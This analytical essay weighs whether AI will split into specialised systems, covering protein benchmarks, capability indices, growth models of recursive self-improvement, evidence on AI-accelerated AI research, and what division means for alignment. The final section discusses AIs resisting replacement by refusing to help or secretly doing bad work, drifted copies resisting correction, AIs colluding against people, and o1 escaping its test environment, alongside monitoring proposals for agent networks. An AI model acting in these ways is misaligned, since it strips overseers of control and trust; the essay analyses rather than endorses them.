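Specialised systems may not keep their lead over general ones. On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. But a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

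Anthropic instead used a general model to coordinate specialised ones. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026), Claude produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 per cent of the individual designs bound. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that the designs came from RFdiffusion3 and many other specialised models. Claude also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens in which experts explained which tools to use, when to trust their scores and what tends to go wrong. Horsman expects specialised models to stay much better at individual steps, while general models decide what to do next. This describes current practice well but is less safe as a forecast, given what happened to o1-ioi.

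General models have already overtaken some specialists at the more basic task of predicting the next amino acid in a protein. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginning of a little-studied bacterial or archaeal protein, then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model has learned about real proteins.

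| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein specialist | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein specialist | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | 1.1 |

Fable 5.2 beat every specialist that Tu ran, though he could run only open ones. This counts against premise 1, since breadth evidently didn't stop Fable 5.2 from being the best. But the results support premise 3. Astra is about as capable as Fable 5.2 overall but has almost none of this skill. Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as expected if they had learned from sequence databases. The ability seems to come from training on proteins rather than from general capability.

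### Whether abilities rise together

To find out how often improvement in one ability comes with improvement in others, we need many models' scores on many tests, not just the results of individual contests. We also need a way to compare models that have never taken the same test, because a model from 2023 would fail almost all of today's hard benchmarks, while current models get nearly full marks on the old ones.

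The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index to solve this. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88 per cent, and one 20 points below, 12 per cent. Models from the years in between took some of the old tests and some of the new ones, so older and newer models can be compared on one scale. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, and Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

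The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, so the existence of the index is not evidence that general ability is one thing. The evidence is that a single number per model accounts for the scores rather well. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that one factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores among dozens of open models, a larger share than the g factor explains in people's test scores.

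Computing power could explain this pattern, just as age explains why shoe size goes up with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16. Suppose three companies each train one program for chess and a separate one for translation, and spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on each. The biggest spender would probably come first in both tasks and the smallest last. Across companies, the two abilities would look like a single ability, even though nothing any program learned about chess helped with translation. Ruan and colleagues' factor did rise with training compute within each family of models.

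To show that learning transfers between tasks, researchers have to change the training for one task and measure performance on the others. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere did this in 2024 by training language models with and without computer code in their data. Adding code improved programming about twelvefold and reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8 per cent, so the transfer was real but small compared with the direct effect.

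The training method also matters. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues gave a general model, Qwen3-14B, further training on mathematics alone. Rewarding correct answers also improved its performance in other subjects, though Salvaggio warned against assuming that rewards for checkable answers have this effect. Training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things.

So premise 3 is about right if it means that training mostly improves performance on tasks similar to those trained on, but false if it means that training does not improve performance on other tasks at all.

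The weaker version gives little support to the argument for fragmentation, because a common cause can improve several abilities at once, just as transfer can. If a new method halves the cost of training, a developer can use it to improve a model's mathematics, translation and knowledge of proteins together, even if none of these helps the others.

### Uneven ability

Models with equal scores on the index can still differ widely. Fable 5.2 and Astra are roughly tied on it, but on Tu's protein test one scored 45 and the other scored 1. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI noticed a milder case in 2025. He found that the largest pattern in the benchmark scores after general ability, which he called "Claudiness", separated out models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision.

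Models also differ in how often they give a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that in autumn 2026 Astra did this on 59 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon on 4 per cent. These differences partly reflect caution rather than knowledge. Knowledge is also hard to measure. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that leading models have stored nearly all the facts they were tested on but fail to recall many of them.

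General language models also struggle to control robots. When Artificial Analysis had them operate a simulated humanoid robot, the best performer, Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks, even though it comes from a model family that writes computer-checkable proofs of research mathematics.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect AI to be "strange", meaning that it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern unlike ours, sometimes within a single subject. They also argue that any single score for such an intelligence will be arbitrary, since someone has to decide how much each ability counts.

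Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how their scores are weighted. In a made-up example, system A scores 95 in mathematics, 60 in factual knowledge and 30 in robot control, while system B scores 80, 70 and 60. With equal weights, B wins by 70 to about 62. If mathematics counts for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, A wins by 85 to 77. Epoch doesn't set weights by hand, but its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect, and few of those benchmarks involve robots.

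Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about cases like A and B. Their objection is weaker when one system is ahead on nearly everything, as is often true when a new model replaces one from two years earlier, because almost any weighting then gives the same order. The index is therefore reasonable for following progress over several years, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular model can do a particular job.

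### The cheapest system that is good enough

Even if a general model becomes the best at some task, specialised systems may still do most of that work, because the cheapest adequate system is often not the best one. A chess program that can beat any human player runs on a phone, so there is little reason to pay for a large language model to play chess instead.

A company that sorts invoices might pay 1 cent per invoice to use a general model, or a hundredth of a cent to use a small specialist that costs $20,000 to develop. The specialist becomes cheaper after about 2 million invoices, and at 10 million it has saved about $79,000. For 50,000 invoices, the general model is cheaper. So specialists do best at tasks that are common and stay the same.

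In 2025, Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA proposed that AI agents use small language models for most steps and a large one when a step needs broader ability. Much of an agent's work consists of narrow, repeated steps, and they estimated that a small model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a large one.

General models can also make specialised models cheaper to run. In the work on 15 protein targets, Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, mostly to run specialised models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a general model then rewrote the code of more than 30 such models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. If the same speed-up applied to the whole design process, $10,000 of computing would cost about $2,500. Better general models may therefore lead people to use specialised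 models more.

This kind of specialisation puts no ceiling on ability. A company that hands its invoices to a small model still has the large one.

### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that we should use one AI for proteins and another for laundry, because they think a system doing both is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either job.

The prediction that specialised systems will outperform general ones has held so far, by a wide margin, for working out the shapes of unfamiliar proteins. It has already failed for predicting the next amino acid in a protein, at least when general systems are compared with open specialised ones. Protein design falls somewhere in between. A similar prediction made in 2024 about mathematics and programming would have looked correct for about a year.

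In reply to the programming case, they accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They think engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still gain from working only on proteins. This fits o1-ioi's defeat by o3, which didn't use the engineers' selection method, but it doesn't explain why the winner was a model with so many other abilities.

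Their exception for general systems that "internally recover" specialisation is harder to assess. Zhou and colleagues found that large models contain neurons that work mainly on one subject. If such neurons are enough to count as specialisation, no success by a general model could be evidence against the claim. The claim would also become one about the parts inside a system, and that version of premise 1 is compatible with a single AI that folds both.

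In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots folding clothes from a dryer with a model called π0. Its developers started from a general model of images and text, trained it on many robots and many tasks, and then trained it further on laundry. That last, specialised step helped. But π0 was built from a general model, as o1-ioi was, and its developers can start again when a better general model comes along.

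## What division does to recursive self-improvement

The evidence so far supports only weak forms of the three premises. Capable systems specialise, coordination takes more resources as they grow, and training on one task usually does little for very different tasks. Even if the strong forms were true, self-improvement could continue, depending on how much each gain in ability helps to produce the next one.

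### The growth equation

A common model of recursive self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^φ

where A is the ability of the AI doing the research, dA/dt is the rate at which that ability grows, k sets the overall pace and φ measures how strongly ability feeds back into growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through what the model implies. When φ is 1, ability grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. When φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is above 1, each takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

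| φ | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years |

Hardly anyone expects ability to become infinite, and Ord assumes that something outside the model would stop the growth first. But the model itself has no ceiling at any value of φ. Even at −1, where each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, ability eventually passes any given level.

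Ord also explains where φ might come from, using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (He is not the Jones who studied the ages of inventors.) If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then

φ = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra research comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, λ is 1. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

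Strictly, this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the central unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI improves by applying its improved abilities to itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction would grow if each neutron led on average to more than one new neutron, and die out if it led to fewer than one.

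In what he calls an intelligence fizzle, returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. An effort of 1,000 might then bring a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain raises the effort to 1,003, which brings a gain of 3.0013, so improvement has all but stopped. This limits self-improvement without any division into parts.

With k slightly above 1, AI research would grow roughly as the world economy does, through many contributors, none of whom matters much alone. With k well above 1, it would explode. Yudkowsky defends the possibility of an explosion partly by pointing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as much evolution as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability did not require exponentially more evolution. An AI could also use its discoveries to make its own brain larger or faster, which people have never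 been able to do.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that claims of such growth are extraordinary and that their defenders have not supplied the evidence they need. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, since at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Fast growth also tends not to last. In a well-known model from 1960, world population becomes infinite in 2026, but in current projections it levels off at around 11 billion.

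Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In chip-making, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, continued only because of a huge increase in people and money.

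The chip example supports his case less than it appears to. Capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research effort than the last to keep the pace steady. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling would supply up to 100 per cent more of them. In the model's terms, λ would be well above β, and growth would be faster than exponential. But chip research also needs factories and experiments, which would not double just because the number of researchers did.

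### Three ways that division slows the loop

If nothing transfers between domains, a system has to split its effort among them. With ten equally demanding domains, each gets a tenth of the effort, so an ability that would have doubled in one year takes ten years to double. This divides k by ten but leaves φ unchanged. The effect is worse if the number of domains grows as the system becomes more capable. If every doubling of ability adds 41 per cent more domains, φ falls by 0.5, which could take it from 1.3 to 0.8. Ability would then still rise without limit, but no longer explosively.

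Parts that depend on one another create a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole because it has not speeded up with the rest. If AI makes a share p of research s times as fast and leaves the remainder as it was, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80 per cent of the work goes ten times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

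| Share of research that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The figure of 3.6 already assumes that researchers move to wherever the work is held up, so they would spend about 71 of every 100 hours on the slow fifth of the job. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, applies the same reasoning to software, where faster coding can at most double the output of code if half the work is other tasks that cannot be sped up.

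If a fixed bottleneck takes up 20 per cent of research time, research can reach at most five times its old speed, however capable the AI becomes. That rules out an explosion driven by this loop. But the bottleneck doesn't limit the ability that research produces, and at the maximum speed, each year would bring five years of progress at the old pace.

The need to coordinate lowers λ, because researchers spend time on meetings and duplicate each other's work. In a field where β is 0.5, φ is 1.5 if doubling the researchers doubles the research. If doubling them adds only 41 per cent more research, λ is 0.5 and φ is 1. Even if extra researchers add nothing, φ is still 0.5. Ability then keeps growing, but ten doublings take 75 years, compared with 3.3 years when φ is 1.5.

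So none of the three sets a ceiling by itself, but this is partly because the equation is a power law. Ord points out that research never stops under a power law, however poor the returns, and that slightly different equations level off easily. He mentions a system "straining under the growing size or complexity" of its own parts as one possible cause of levelling off, which is the strongest version of premise 2.

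Whether such strain stops growth depends on the design. Suppose every link between two parts takes an hour of upkeep a week and each part can spare five hours. If every part is linked to every other, upkeep uses up all the spare time at 11 parts and the system stops growing. If the parts form nested groups of ten, as described earlier, there are always fewer than five links per part, so upkeep never uses up the spare time. Coordination therefore limits growth only if all the parts must stay in direct contact and the system cannot find a way around that.

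### Returns if intelligence is compact

The LessWrong post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* argues that the returns on improving a mind are far greater if one method works across domains than if each domain needs its own. Its author thinks an intelligence explosion might not happen in the second case.

In an invented example, there are 100 domains with equal numbers of errors, and one unit of effort halves the errors in whatever it improves. If intelligence is compact, ten units halve the errors in every domain ten times, removing 99.9 per cent of them. If it is an ensemble, ten units halve the errors in only ten domains, removing 5 per cent of the total. Removing 99.9 per cent would then take 1,000 units, a hundred times the effort for the same result.

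The post reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by adding economics. It examines ways of making money from accurate predictions, such as selling insurance, and finds that each further gain in accuracy is worth exponentially less than the last. If gains also stay within one domain, eventually nobody may find it worthwhile to pay for a more intelligent machine. That would limit improvement in practice, though a different investor or a cheaper computer could raise the limit.

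The author concedes that the result isn't general, because a small lead in accuracy can be worth a great deal in a market where the winner takes most of the reward. A commenter added that a bet's value depends on how much better you are than the person on the other side, so returns might rise steeply until an AI matches people and fall only after that. Another asked why an AI that can run in parallel shouldn't learn every domain. It could, but 100 copies learning one domain each would need 100 times the computing power of one.

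### One specialist that builds the others

All these calculations assume that a system must improve in every domain separately, but it may need to improve in only one. If AI research is itself a domain, a specialist in it could build specialists in all the others, as Chalmers suggested.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 on the basis of this idea. He agrees that current models are narrow, since GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. Yet GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3, from 2020, at basically everything, and the people who improved the models were experts in machine learning, not video editing. He expects AIs that are good at machine-learning research to make that much progress in a single year.

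Patel thinks AI research suits this kind of automation because so much of it is easy to check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods also work on problems they weren't designed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also works for images.

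Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on, and collecting the data to train for them. If that work takes experts in each field, AI research is not one domain. Patel replied with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples.

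The reply is good evidence about learning from text, which is plentiful, but weaker evidence about fields where the necessary data does not exist yet. Even a brilliant AI researcher can't train a model on the results of a drug trial that nobody has run. Ord also notes that performance may level off where a computer cannot check a model's answers. Even unlimited computing power might then leave an AI worse than people at some things.

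Still, the objection defeats premise 3 as an argument for a ceiling. The premise concerns whether skill at AI research makes a system better at medicine, but self-improvement only requires that this skill helps to build a system that is better at medicine, which is much easier.

### Whether a designer can build its better

Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a single designer could start an intelligence explosion, and a reason to think that several might. His agents only list mathematical truths, forever. He ranks them using ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually far larger ordinals. A computer program can serve as the name of an ordinal, and an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all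 those whose names it recognises.

Alexander proved that if agent A knows the code of agent B, and also knows that B is never wrong, then A is more intelligent than B by this measure. The proof has three steps:

1. A uses B's code to write a program that lists every ordinal name B recognises.
2. Because A knows that B is never wrong, A knows that everything on the list really does name an ordinal.
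3. The program that produces the list is then itself the name of a larger ordinal, and A knows this.

A designer would normally know the code of the machine it designs and would want that machine to have no false mathematical beliefs. Under those conditions, the new machine must rank below its designer.

If two designers each write half of the code and hide their half from the other, neither knows all of it, so the theorem does not apply and their creation might outrank them both. Each designer is then a sub-intelligence, and dividing the knowledge between them removes an obstacle to improvement, although Alexander does not show that they would succeed.

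The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on present AI. Developers can see every number inside a model they have trained and still can't be sure that it is never wrong, so the result doesn't apply to a single developer either. The measure also ignores speed because it gives every agent unlimited time to think, so a machine could rank below its designer and still do a century of research in a year.

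### Cycle times and finite limits

Ord's main addition to the growth equation is what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in steps, because developers have to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with the next one. Ord proves that ability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

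He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. But if no cycle can take less than three months, the speed doubles every three months once cycles reach that length. That is a 16-fold increase each year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

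Yudkowsky's reactor shows the same effect. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Division into interdependent parts matters most for cycle time, because the slowest necessary step sets the minimum. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

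Ord thinks a plausible path has four phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over and the cycles shorten. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, ability levels off.

He lists several possible causes of the levelling off. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some facts. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible form that falls well short of what other technologies could do. Training data may be missing for some skills, or the process may stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Most of these limits would apply equally to a mind with no parts. The exception is missing data, which could leave a system far ahead in some domains and stuck in others.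 How much that matters depends on how well learning in one domain transfers to others.

### AI research by AI in 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

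If such tasks made up the whole of research, and agents did their share instantly, research could speed up by at most 1.3 times in March and 1.85 times in October. Real research also includes longer tasks and choosing what to study, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how quickly the limit can rise as the share of work that agents can't do shrinks. The gap between 79 and 25 per cent also suggests that AI research is less of a single domain than it would have to be for Patel's argument to hold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

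The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

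METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

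METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, because we would see it both near the start of an explosion and if AI had instantly automated half of research and could do no more.

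OpenAI was more cautious in September. In an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

Deciding what to study may be one of those bottlenecks. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI may keep some decisions with people for the sake of control, so this division of labour does not prove that agents would make them badly.

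### Naam, Patel and the moving bottleneck

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop's strength works like k in Yudkowsky's reactor, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Each unit of improvement from outside the loop would then produce a total of 1.11 to 1.25 units before the effect died away. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but he thinks it takes exponentially more resources to maintain and may need better AI just to keep up the pace.

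He wrote in September, before METR's assessment, and one of his arguments was that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubling of Anthropic's pace weakens that argument but doesn't refute his estimate, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still add a lot to progress that people and money are driving. Patel and Naam differ mainly over whether AI's contribution to research will grow faster than research gets harder, which is the comparison between λ and β again.

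Self-improvement could also fall between an explosion and a halt, with the bottleneck moving from one part of the work to another. If AI speeds up coding, choosing experiments becomes the slow step. If AI then gets better at choosing experiments, researchers wait for computers instead. Progress never stops, but it is always slower than the fastest part of the work would allow.

If AI research goes that way, the slowest step should keep changing. For example, OpenAI's agents might improve from 25 to 80 per cent on code for serving models but improve less on some other kind of task. Research would keep speeding up, but by less than the agents' best skills improve.

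If a bottleneck were tightening, the same step would stay slow for years despite heavy investment, researchers would spend more and more of their time on it, and each new model would improve less than the one before. In an intelligence explosion, the cycles from one model to the next would get shorter, each cycle would bring larger gains, and no step would lag behind. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for the main stages of training. He also warns that no finite record of growth can prove that the growth will run away, since processes that end very differently can follow the same early curve.

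Patel's claim about specialists should be tested separately. If AI takes over most AI research and the resulting models are still poor at work without checkable answers, such as editing his videos, skill at building AI does not carry over to other work as widely as he expects.

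## What division would mean for AI alignment

A team of specialists could keep improving itself, so division alone would not make a powerful AI less powerful. But it could make the AI easier or harder to align, that is, to give the aims its developers intend. The effect depends largely on whether the parts have different aims or only do different work.

### Divided labour and divided aims

Parts of a system divide their labour when they do different work, and they divide their aims when they try to bring about different results. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, the agents that looked for proofs of opposite conclusions had conflicting tasks but the same aim, because either proof would have solved the problem.

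The parts of a system can have conflicting aims even when each does exactly what its developers trained it to do. Suppose a company has one agent that buys packaging and another that runs the warehouse. Buying in bulk costs $6,000 a month for packaging and $5,000 for storage, while small orders cost $9,000 and $1,000. An agent that aims to minimise the company's total costs chooses small orders, which save $1,000 a month. But a buying agent rewarded only for low prices buys in bulk, and a warehouse agent rewarded only for low storage costs then has a reason to turn the deliveries away, even if the two agents share all their information.

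The company could reward both agents for reducing total costs instead. With thousands of agents, though, it is hard to tell whose work changed the total, so developers have a reason to go back to narrower rewards.

### Gans's argument that an AI would hold back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) argues that an AI might refuse to create specialists with aims of their own. He starts from a well-known thought experiment about an AI that has the single goal of making paperclips and takes over all the world's resources to do it. In his model, any agent can take everything that a less powerful agent owns. The AI starts with no power, and the argument then goes as follows:

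1. The AI could make more paperclips with more resources, so it has a reason to gain power.
2. It can improve itself only by building other AIs with narrower goals. To gain power, it would have to build a specialist whose goal is power.
3. That specialist would have different interests from its maker, would want more than its maker owns and would become stronger than its maker.
4. The specialist would therefore take its maker's resources, leaving the paperclip AI unable to make any paperclips.
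5. An AI intelligent enough to foresee this never switches the specialist on.

The paperclip AI would still build research specialists, because in the model they cannot take anything by force. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI could get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence would leave nobody worse off.

Step 2 is a stronger claim than premise 1 of the argument for fragmentation, because it makes specialisation the only way to improve and gives every specialist its own goal. But OpenAI's o3 is a general model, and it overtook a specialised version of o1 at programming. People made that improvement, not o3 itself, but it shows that a system can get better at something without creating an agent that cares only about that. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve as a single system and keep its original goals.

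The model also separates research from power more sharply than seems realistic. A research AI that learns to find flaws in software has learned much of what it needs to break into computers. And the argument doesn't rule out a person building a power-seeking AI directly.

The most important premise is that the AI cannot align what it makes. Gans considers a specialist whose goal is to gather resources and hand them over to its maker. He argues that the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough power, or that its maker would not need it again, so it would keep running and use up resources that could have become paperclips. This worry is reasonable for an agent with a narrow, unlimited goal. It is less convincing if the AI gives the work of gaining power to a copy of itself that also cares about paperclips, because the two would then divide the work while sharing the same goal.

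### Whether an AI can align its successor

An AI that copies its goal into a successor can end up competing with it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib gives the example of an AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it copies this goal into a more capable successor, the successor gets credit only for its own paperclips. The two then compete for the same steel, like two runners who both want to win the same race.

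The maker could avoid this by having both AIs count the same total. But a system can also pick up unwanted subgoals in training, such as avoiding shutdown, and its maker may have no way to detect them. Salib thinks an AI that modifies its own code runs a similar risk. If its goals changed along the way, the new version would aim to keep the new goals rather than restore the old ones.

Copies that work apart for many years, like those on Earth and Mars, could have the same problem if each keeps learning from its own experience, because training that improves a copy's skills may also change its aims. Engineers could limit this by merging the copies often or checking each one against a stored original. They would have to start early, since a copy whose aims had already changed might resist.

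Salib argues that whether an AI will choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved AI could threaten it, and aligning that improved AI. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it will probably do so. If it recognises the danger but can't yet align a successor, it has a reason to wait. He expects most AIs to be in this second position, because human-level intelligence is enough to understand the risk but has not been enough to solve alignment. He therefore predicts a pause in progress at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

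AIs that don't want to be replaced may be replaced anyway, because AI companies decide whether to train the next model and already use current models to help. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled, which gives no sign of a pause. An AI could try to prevent its replacement by refusing to help or by secretly doing bad work. Secret sabotage would itself be an alignment failure, even if it slowed progress.

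Salib also suggests that AIs could cooperate to avoid a race to improve themselves, and could do so more easily than people can. If so, they could also cooperate against people.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler proposes that we avoid creating agents with broad aims. In his services model, the systems that develop AI are separate from the ones that people use. For example, a development system builds a translation program, and people test it before release. The program may draw on more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Gathering resources for the future would not serve that task, and the program does not redesign itself.

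Drexler also argues that making a system more efficient at a limited task can make it safer. A program optimised to translate efficiently will not have spare capacity for planning a takeover, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Users can also check one service's plan by having a competing service criticise it. He thinks developers can prevent the two from colluding, for example by using fixed programs that cannot negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes. In his view, a general agent that rewrites itself would add risk without offering anything services could not provide.

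The main objection is that people want agents and will pay for them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ended up about 3.6 times as large. Some runs with enormous growth pull these averages up. The median lead was 2.6 points a year. If that lead stayed constant, the economy with agents would be about two-thirds larger after 20 years. The model assumes that alignment has been solved.

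These figures suggest a strong incentive to build AI that works without supervision, but such AI need not be unified. Sytsma's assistive AI falls behind because, by definition, the number of people limits what it can do. Drexler's services could automate research completely, so they would not have that limit.

Customers create the pull towards unified agents, because they would rather hand over a whole job than manage 20 separate services. Whoever connects those services into a system that pursues a goal for months has built an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are already making their models more agentic because users want this. It adds that training for harder problems tends to make models more agentic anyway, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

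Drexler accepts part of this objection. He says there is no clear line between agents and other systems, and that connected services might begin to behave like a dangerous agent without anyone intending it. His model therefore works better as advice on how to build AI than as a prediction of what people will build.

### A patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider what happens if people do connect large numbers of agents. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can do all these tasks together although no single agent can. The network might develop gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work, possibly without anyone noticing at first.

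They propose running such agents inside a controlled market, with four layers of defence:

| Layer | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Market rules | Agents pay a deposit that they lose if they cause harm; activity pauses if it rises suspiciously fast |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to manipulation; a reliable way to shut the agent down |
| Monitoring | Independent human overseers; software that looks for unusually close-knit groups of agents |
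| Law and regulation | Liability, compulsory insurance and taxes on groups that gather too much computing power |

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network like this may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Overseers can record the messages agents send one another and block some connections, but the reasoning inside a single model is harder to observe.

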